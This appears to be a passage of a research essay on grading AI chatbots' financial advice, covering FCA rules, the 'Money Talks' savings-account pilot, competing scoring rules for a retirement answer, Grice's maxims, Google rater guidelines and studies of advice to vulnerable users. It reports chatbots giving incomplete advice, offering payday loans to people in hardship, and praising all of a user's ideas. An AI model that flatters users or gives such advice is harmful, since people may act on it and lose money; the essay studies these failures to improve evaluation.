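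That review, which the FCA's board commissioned from executive director Sheldon Mills, came out in July 2026. It found the present system of regulating particular activities broadly sound, but under pressure where unregulated chatbots shape people's decisions. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) explains that the review did not recommend extending regulation to these chatbots immediately. It called instead for a short study of their effects within three to six months. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*.

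In September, members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether it should regulate platforms such as ChatGPT (Hughes, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026). In October, the FCA urged AI companies to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). Jessica Rusu of the FCA said that the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice was becoming blurred. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that it would not advocate a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). For now, the FCA is relying on AI companies to deal with much of the problem voluntarily.

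An authorised firm can use AI to deliver targeted support. During the FCA's consultation, eight organisations said the two were hard to reconcile because AI can tailor an answer to an individual, while targeted support can be tailored only to a group. The FCA replied that its rules focus on outcomes and can accommodate new technology.

### "Money Talks": simpler words and worse choices

The FCA's own researchers had already tested whether language models could help consumers. Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025), in *Money Talks*, describe two pilots, one on definitions and one on choosing a savings account. (The note is research and not a statement of FCA policy.)

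In the first pilot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to define 241 financial and economic terms, with an example of each, as if to an eight-year-old in the UK. The three prompts ranged from a bare request to one with 20 sample definitions. The models were versions from November 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the marking is still instructive.

Two FCA staff members rated each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and the quality of the example. They rated accuracy and misinformation separately because a definition that leaves something out can be inaccurate without containing anything false. With one of the GPT-4 prompts, 82% of accuracy ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 96% for absence of misinformation. Many of the weaker definitions were incomplete. One explained "contracting in" without mentioning pensions, and another made it sound as if direct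 deposits were only for wages.

The researchers also used two automated measures. The first was a readability formula that counts long sentences and words outside a list of simple ones. The human-written definitions scored at the reading level of a 14- to 16-year-old, and the best GPT-4 definitions at that of a nine- or ten-year-old. The second was a similarity score that compared the meaning of each new definition with the human-written original.

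Neither measure had a meaningful relationship with the total human score. Similarity did predict accuracy slightly, with a rise of 0.1 on its 0-to-1 scale linked to a 1.7-point higher chance of a good accuracy rating. This may be because the human markers had also seen the original definitions. The researchers found 49 clear disagreements. In 21 of them, the markers gave high ratings to definitions that were harder to read than the originals, which suggests that experts cared more about precision than ordinary readers might. In another 15, a good definition scored low on similarity because it took a different approach from the original.

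Simple language also caused mistakes. One definition implied that money from a debit card was "magic", and another explained compound interest as money fruit. A readability formula can't detect that these are misleading. A definition of an annuity compared it to a birthday cake handed out over time, which readers have to translate back into money before they can use it.

The second pilot tested what people did with such text. Ahmed and colleagues recruited 9,305 UK adults and asked them to choose an account for a saver who already had emergency savings, could put away £200 a month in cash for at least a year and wanted the best interest rate. The right choice was a regular saver account, and the other options were an easy-access account, a fixed-term account and a cash ISA. The researchers randomly gave each participant a human-written question-and-answer page, the same page with an optional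 chatbot, or only the chatbot.

| | Page only | Page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Correct answers about savings accounts | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Correct answers about compound interest | 87% | 88% | 86% |

Adding the chatbot to the page made no real difference, but replacing the page with it lowered the share of right choices from 49% to 37%. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened it and so saw no guidance, but that explains only part of the drop. If those people picked one of the four accounts at random, about 41% of the others chose correctly, which is still well below 49%. Even people who asked the chatbot at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time.

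The chatbot was a poor imitation of a real one, because participants could only click on three prepared questions and the researchers had selected the language model's answers in advance. It also showed text in larger blocks than the page did. Because the wording and layout changed together, the experiment can't show whether simpler language helped or hurt.

People who saw only the page answered 85% of the questions about savings accounts correctly, yet about half chose the wrong account. The chatbot had a large effect on which account people chose but barely changed what they understood. A grader who checked only whether an answer was clear and accurate, or even whether readers understood it, would have missed most of the harm.

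The harm in this case was small. Someone who saves £200 a month has an average balance of about £1,300 over the first year, so an account paying three percentage points less would cost them about £39. The same kind of mistake with a pension could cost thousands. People who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, even though those who had only the chatbot made worse choices. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

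### Grading a chatbot by the legal test

The FCA's rule on assumptions is the easiest part for a grader to adopt. The grader can list the assumptions behind a short answer and identify which ones would make it unsuitable if they were false. "About 25 times your yearly spending" assumes that the person has no other income in retirement. That assumption added $600,000 to the target in the earlier example, so an authorised firm would have to check it. A chatbot could ask about other income or add "minus any pension you'll receive". But the FCA accepts average life expectancy as an assumption. The resulting list of required elements would be shorter than a list of everything an adviser might mention.

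The rest of the test is harder to apply, because a suggestion has to be suitable for someone in a defined group. A firm chooses the group and checks that the customer belongs to it. A chatbot that receives only "How much do I need to retire?" has no information about the user's age or plans, so the grader has to choose the group. Hardly any short answers are suitable for everyone who might ask, but many are suitable for a typical user. Two graders who apply the same legal test could therefore still disagree about an answer, but over who the user is rather than how much detail to expect.

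Firms can also turn people away. The FCA expects that targeted support will probably be the wrong service for someone if the firm can't find a suitable suggestion without looking at their whole situation. Many of Saturn's hard questions would surely fall into this category because they involve interacting tax rules. A grader who followed the FCA would pass a chatbot that explained the issue and referred the user to an adviser, but would also give full marks to a chatbot that referred everyone without helping them.

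One way round this is to use the aim the FCA gives in *COBS 9B Targeted support* (2026), which is to put customers "in a better position" than if they had not received the support. The FCA meant this to guide firms' intentions, not to test individual suggestions, but it would work well as a test for chatbots, since a referral that the user can't afford to follow leaves them no better off. To apply it, researchers would need to know what people do without any answer. Even the "Money Talks" experiment can't show whether its chatbot was better than no guidance, because the researchers didn't deliberately leave any group without it.

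Firms and chatbots differ most in liability. According to International Adviser's *Finance firms could face FOS complaints for unsuitable targeted support*, firms can face complaints if they knew, or should have known, that a suggestion was unsuitable, and they can't contract out of their duties to customers. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad answer will usually bear the whole loss. That is a good reason to mark chatbots more strictly than firms when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse. For example, a grader could fail any answer that tells a user to combine their pensions without asking what guarantees they would lose, but accept a one-line answer about building an emergency fund.

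The legal test also depends on facts that a grader can't see in the answer. A firm that had checked the customer's age, savings and health could lawfully say "Cut your withdrawals to 5%", but the same advice could be reckless from a chatbot that had asked nothing. A grader would need the whole conversation, including anything the user had said about a mortgage, to tell which case applied.

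## One retirement answer under each scoring rule, and which standard should decide

Suppose the person who will spend $60,000 a year in retirement and receive $24,000 of Social Security asks three chatbots, "How much do I need to retire?" The first answers, "About 25 times your yearly spending." The second answers, "About 25 times what you need from savings each year, which means your spending minus Social Security and any other pension. Allow more if you'll stop work early." The third first asks when the person wants to stop work and how much they will get each year from Social Security and other pensions. When the person says 67 and $24,000, it replies, "Take $24,000 off your yearly spending and multiply the rest by 25."

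The table shows how these replies might do under six scoring rules. The verdicts are only illustrative, since none of the studies graded these replies and another grader could reasonably mark them differently. The rubric still requires the multiple of 25, the subtraction of Social Security, and a warning that early retirement raises the target.

| Scoring rule | Short answer | Fuller answer | Two questions, then an answer |
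|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass scoring | Fail | Pass | Fail on the first message, probably pass on the last |
| Correct, incomplete or incorrect | Incomplete | Correct | Correct |
| Five criteria, total out of 100 | 60 | 77 | 76 |
| Accuracy and coverage, scored separately | 100% and 33% | 100% and 100% | 100% and 67% to 100% |
| Simulated saver who follows it exactly | Saves $600,000 too much | Saves the right amount | Saves the right amount |
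| Suitable for a defined group | Only for people with no other income | Yes | Yes |

### Why the verdicts differ

Under all-pass scoring, the short answer fails because it has only one of the three required elements. "About ten times your yearly spending" would also fail, though it could leave this person with a third less than they need. A three-way label distinguishes the two answers, and by Vitali's standard the short answer would probably be incomplete.

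The total of 60 comes from the same invented marks as before. The fuller answer gains most on warnings. The chatbot that asks questions does almost as well because its answer is more relevant, and Which? let chatbots ask for details before marking them. A test that marks only the first message would give this chatbot no marks. Even its last message doesn't contain the warning about early retirement, so a strict grader could give credit for the warning only by accepting the question about age as a substitute.

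The short answer gets full marks for accuracy if the grader treats its failure to mention Social Security as an omission rather than an error. A grader who gives generic advice half marks for accuracy, as in the Chinese fund benchmark, would give the answer 50%.

If savings earn 4% a year after inflation, the simulated saver who follows the short answer would put away about $10,700 more a year for 30 years to build up $600,000 they don't need. But real people often save less than they intend. Someone who only ever reaches two thirds of a target would end up with $1 million after the short answer, $100,000 more than they need, and $600,000 after the fuller answer, $300,000 too little. The worse answer would leave this person better off. This doesn't justify giving everyone the wrong target, but it means that a verdict based on outcomes depends heavily on how closely people follow advice.

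The last row uses the UK test for targeted support. As a grading rule, that test would fail the short answer for most Americans, because the answer assumes their only income will come from savings.

The fuller answer passes under every scoring rule and is only 22 words longer, so much of the disagreement about the short answer comes from two missing facts, not its length. The disagreement returns if the grader also requires the answer to cover health insurance before 65, tax, long-term care and a partner's needs. The fuller answer then covers three of the seven required elements and fails under all-pass scoring, although it still gives the person in the example the right savings target.

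### The case for the expert standard

People can't ask about a missing fact if they don't know it's missing. Danielle Harrison, the financial planner whose chatbot changed its recommendation from an S corporation to an LLC, kept adding details because she knew the subject. Without that background, she told WNYC, she would have come away with the wrong answer. Swarn Chatterjee, who helped compare the seven chatbots' answers to household questions, says in Peat's article that two people of the same age and income can have quite different goals, and that someone who can't interpret an answer may follow a strategy that doesn't suit them.

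Confident wording also makes people more likely to act. WNYC reports that David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio, asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise towards debt or into a Roth IRA, and followed its suggestion to choose the Roth. The right choice depends partly on the interest rate on the debt. If the rate was 22% and the investments earned 7%, putting $5,000 into the Roth instead of towards the debt would cost him about $750 in the first year, before any tax benefit. At 4%, the Roth would probably be the better choice. Kendrick is careful enough to see a human adviser once a year and to tell the chatbot to stop when it praises all his ideas, but many people do neither.

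Some mistakes are also permanent. A person who overspends on groceries can spend less next month, but someone who buys the wrong lifetime annuity usually can't return it. Unlike a professional, a first-time buyer may not know which decisions are hard to undo.

The best counterargument is that these reasons support including the facts that would change a decision, while an expert's list also contains points that come from professional duty or habit. An important warning doesn't help a user who stops reading before reaching it.

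### The case for the user standard

Many people who ask a money question want to know roughly where they stand. A 30-year-old who thinks $200,000 will be enough to retire on learns something useful from the answer "25 times your yearly spending", even if the exact target is wrong. They have decades to refine the target, and how much they save next month may not depend on whether it is $900,000 or $1.5 million.

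For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is also no advice at all, as the low take-up of regulated advice in the UK suggests. In JD Power's survey, the largest group using AI for financial help were people the company calls "overextended", who might be slightly over budget and have some debt. According to WNYC, they asked how to stretch their money and got suggestions such as buying store-brand cereal. Few of them would pay an adviser for that. More than a third of the AI users surveyed said the advice had helped them make smarter decisions, about the same as the share who found their bank's advice helpful. Sharon Bloodworth, who runs a wealth management firm, says AI is wrong more often than right in her experience, but she too sees an opportunity to reach people who have no adviser.

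A defender of the expert standard can reply that no advice is sometimes safer than bad advice. A saver who never hears about moving a pension will probably leave it where it is and keep any guarantees it carries. A bad answer can persuade them to give those up. A person who wants only a rough idea today may also rely on it in ten years, when they decide whether to resign.

This argument is strong for questions about pension transfers but weak for questions about cereal. Even for pensions, it doesn't justify an expert-length answer to every question, since a chatbot could say in one sentence that the pension may have valuable guarantees and that the user should check for them before moving it.

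### Grice's maxim of quantity

The philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle is that people in a conversation contribute what its purpose requires. His maxim of quantity covers how much they should say. The blog post *logic and conversation* (2020) quotes the maxim's two parts from Grice's 1975 essay. The first is to be "as informative as is required", and the second is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required."

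Both parts depend on the purpose of the conversation, so the right amount of detail does too. "About 25 times" could be detailed enough for the 30-year-old but far too brief for a 61-year-old about to resign, even if both type the same question. This supports the user standard. A professional who raises long-term care with the 30-year-old would be giving true but unnecessary information.

Grice called the second part disputable, because saying too much might only waste time. But he added that extra information can confuse people, or mislead them into thinking there must be some point to it. For example, warning someone with £3,000 in savings about inheritance tax might make them worry about a tax they will never owe.

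The first part of the maxim also gives the expert side a good argument. The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature* explains that under Grice's assumptions, listeners can expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant, brief and just as informative as necessary. They therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In an example from *Chapter 8* of an eCampusOntario textbook, Aya asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo says only that Raj fed the cat, and Aya concludes that Raj didn't clean the litterbox.

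Someone who reads "25 times your yearly spending" may similarly conclude that nothing else belongs in the calculation, so an omission can give a false impression even if every word is true. Adding "before Social Security" would prevent this. Grice's maxims describe how cooperative speakers should talk to one another. Nobody has shown how far people apply them to chatbots, but a fluent answer in ordinary English surely encourages them to.

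### How Google's raters mark money pages

Google gives the people who rate its search results a manual, *General Guidelines* (2025), for judging how well a result answers a question. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, confirms that the edition of 11 September 2025 was still current in October 2026. In 2023, Google said it had about 16,000 raters, all employed through outside companies.

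Google's raters give two separate scores. For Page Quality, they judge how trustworthy a page is and how well it achieves its purpose, and they have to ignore what the person searched for. For Needs Met, they judge how well the result serves the search. If someone asks how many octaves a guitar has and the result shows the number for a piano, it fails on Needs Met even if it links to an excellent page about pianos.

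Needs Met is close to the user standard. Its highest grade, Fully Meets, is only for searches where nearly everyone wants the same specific thing. The manual contrasts "what is the social security retirement age", which has a short factual answer, with "retirement planning", which is complicated and depends on the person. "How much do I need to retire?" is a search of the second kind, so neither the short answer nor an adviser's full list could get the highest grade.

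The next grade, Highly Meets, has no length requirement. Google says a result can satisfy people because it is short and easy to understand, but adds that completeness may be critically important for very complex subjects and for money questions where "a short answer could be misleading". The short retirement answer would probably miss this grade because of Social Security, while the fuller one might get it.

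Google is also stricter about accuracy on topics that could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, such as how to invest money. It calls these "Your Money or Your Life" topics. To identify them, raters consider whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask their friends. A chatbot grader could use the same two questions. Most people would ask a friend how to spend less on food, but a careful person would want an expert's advice before transferring a pension.

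The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a searcher sees several results and can open another if one is too brief, whereas a chatbot usually gives a single answer. Google also combines its raters' scores into an average from 0 to 100, which is a poor way to detect rare but serious failures. Rijo reports that Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice-president of search, estimated in court that losing Wikipedia would lower that average by only about half a point. A missing warning about one pension rule would then have no noticeable effect, so a grader who cares about such a warning has to score the harm of omitting it directly.

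### Putting a price on an omission

To judge how material an omission is, and to compare it with others, a grader can estimate

expected cost = chance the fact applies × chance the user acts without checking × cost if they do

The pension mistake from Saturn's test could have cost a saver £17,500. Suppose an answer leaves out the rule that would have prevented it, the rule applies to one asker in 50, and half of those people act without checking. The expected cost is 1/50 × 1/2 × £17,500, or £175 per asker. Suppose instead that an answer about savings accounts leaves out a slightly better rate. If this affects half of askers, and half of those act without checking and lose £20 each, the expected cost is £5 per asker.

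Most people who ask about the pension lose nothing if the answer omits the pension rule, but one in 100 loses £17,500. A grader who thinks about a typical user would ignore the omission and notice the savings rate, even though the omission matters more.

Apart from the £17,500, these inputs are guesses. The next table shows how much the results change with other plausible guesses.

| | Pension rule | Savings rate |
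|---|---|---|
| Chance the fact applies | 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 to 3 in 4 |
| Chance the user acts without checking | 1 in 10 to 3 in 4 | 1 in 10 to 3 in 4 |
| Cost | £17,500 | £10 to £40 |
| Expected cost per asker | £9 to £656 | £0.25 to £22.50 |

The ranges overlap, so omitting the pension rule could in principle matter less than omitting the savings rate. But much of the uncertainty is about how often people act without checking, which may be similar for both. If it is the same, the pension omission is always worse, because the other two inputs give at least £87.50 for the pension and at most £30 for the savings rate. So the method is better for ranking omissions than for estimating what each one costs.

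The cost is also hard to define in the retirement example. A person who saves $600,000 too much still has the money, but has lost some of what they could have enjoyed earlier, and perhaps a few years of retirement. Suppose they value that loss at only $10,000, that nine in ten askers will receive Social Security, and that one in ten of those relies on the short answer without checking. The expected cost is still $900 per asker, which easily justifies adding "minus Social Security" to the answer.

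### Who could measure the inputs

The chance that a fact applies is the easiest input to measure. HMRC knows how many people pay a particular pension charge, and the US government knows how many retirees receive Social Security. But people who ask chatbots about a subject may differ from the general population, and only the companies that run the chatbots can see what users ask.

It is harder to find out whether people act on an answer without checking it. The Uswitch survey that asked about this covered health and careers as well as money, and it counted people rather than answers. Data from OpenAI's linked accounts could show more if users agreed to its use.

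Surveys of losses are a rough check on the calculation. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). If those answers are accurate, the average loss was at least $19 per adult. But that figure leaves out gains, and a person whose shares fell may blame the chatbot for a loss the market caused. It also doesn't show whether the advice was false or incomplete.

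The formula alone would justify a very long answer, because even a £5 warning is worth more than the few seconds it takes to read. But each added warning may make people stop reading. Suppose the pension warning is worth £175 to anyone who reads it, and 80% of users read an answer containing only that warning. The answer is then worth an average of £140 per asker. If the chatbot adds ten warnings worth £5 each and only half of users read the longer answer, the average falls to £112.50, half of £225, even though the formula favoured each addition.

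For this reason, the user standard should decide whether an answer is correct, with experts supplying much of the evidence. A pension specialist is the best person to say which rules exist and what it costs to break them. But a specialist's training doesn't cover how many users a rule affects, what they will do or how much they will read. When nobody knows these things and the loss could be large and permanent, a grader should assume that people will act on the answer, which brings the two standards close together.

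### When asking beats answering

A chatbot doesn't always need to ask for a missing fact. The fuller retirement answer tells people to subtract Social Security, which they can do themselves. Asking would only delay the answer, and some people will give up if they have to answer questions before they get any help.

Harrison's case is different because no single number could have corrected the chatbot's first answer. She had told it that her husband was joining her firm and asked how they should structure it. A list of conditions would soon become unmanageable, since even five yes-or-no facts have 32 possible combinations, whereas five questions would identify the right one.

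The chatbot also had good reason to expect that Harrison could answer. A business owner knows what the firm earns and who owns it, but may not know that these facts matter. That is the best situation for a question: the user has the fact, the chatbot knows why it matters, and the answer could change the recommendation. (An American LLC can also choose to be taxed as an S corporation, so a good adviser might have questioned whether she had to choose between them at all.)

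A chatbot often needs to ask only one question. Which? found that chatbots tended to give American information unless the tester's question made clear that the user was in the UK. Asking "Which country are you in?" would have prevented the mistake about how far back travel insurers look, and the user could answer in seconds. A chatbot could also give a provisional answer along with its question, so that a user who leaves without replying still has something useful. For example, it could say, "About 25 times your yearly spending, minus any pension. When do you plan to stop work?"

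A grader should give a chatbot credit for asking a question only if the user's answer could change the advice. Otherwise a chatbot could earn marks by asking about everything, just as it can earn marks under all-pass scoring by warning about everything.

### The same omission for someone with less money

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much the verdict on an answer depends on who receives it. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general finance and health questions based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in each field wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as low income, heavy debt, illness or isolation.

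An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on how likely harm was, how severe it would be and whether the answer had adequate safeguards. It rated the same answers with and without the client's profile. Without a profile, the typical rating was 5, or "safe". With the profile, the typical rating for the financial answers was slightly higher for clients of low vulnerability, stayed about the same for those of medium vulnerability and fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for those of high vulnerability.

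Nobody checked the judge's ratings against those of human experts, and a judge given details of a client's debts and illness may be biased towards finding danger. The direction of the result is still plausible, because people with less money have less room for a mistake. Suppose a chatbot tells two people to put all their spare cash towards a credit card and doesn't mention keeping a reserve. Each then needs $500 for a car repair. One pays from other savings, so the omission does little harm. The other takes out a payday loan at $15 per $100 every two weeks and pays $300 in fees before clearing it eight weeks later.

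That $300 loss also matters more than it would to a richer person. When γ equals 1 in the life cycle model, an extra dollar is worth three times as much to someone who lives on $20,000 a year as to someone who lives on $60,000. A grader could apply the same weight in the omission test and count the $300 as $900.

Asking users about their circumstances helps only partly. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to each question. Ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge that hadn't seen the profile. Users' choice of facts wasn't the main reason for the gap, since on the financial questions an average of 3.75 of the five facts they said they were most likely to mention were also among the professionals' top five.

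Researchers at the University of Canberra found a similar weakness when they tested ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Their Stuff article about the study, *Ever used or thought of using artificial intelligence (AI) for financial advice?*, describes three invented users: a recent graduate saving for a home, a pregnant woman whose partner didn't share money, and a single parent whose cousin had recommended cryptocurrency. The prompts stated how each person was vulnerable, but the chatbots didn't respond appropriately, and some of their advice could have made the harm worse. The study itself, *What could possibly go wrong*, reports that Perplexity often told users to see a professional but gave little detail. The single parent may not be able to afford a professional.

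So a grader should check whether an answer uses what the person has said, as well as whether the chatbot asked. Even a complete maternity budget would be no use to the pregnant woman if it relied on both partners' pay.

An even-handed list of options can also be harmful. The Australian consumer group CHOICE reports that Ally Stuart, a financial counsellor in the country, objected when chatbots presented payday loans to people in hardship as part of a supposedly balanced answer. The chatbots were older models, but a rubric that rewards coverage could still give marks for including the loans, and someone who can't pay this week's rent may well choose the option that pays out fastest.

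The largest group of AI users in JD Power's survey were overextended, so a grader who assumes the typical user has comfortable savings is probably wrong. For a question about paying off debt, the better default is someone slightly over budget with no cash reserve. An answer that tells this person to put every spare dollar toward the credit card should fail unless it also tells them to keep some cash.
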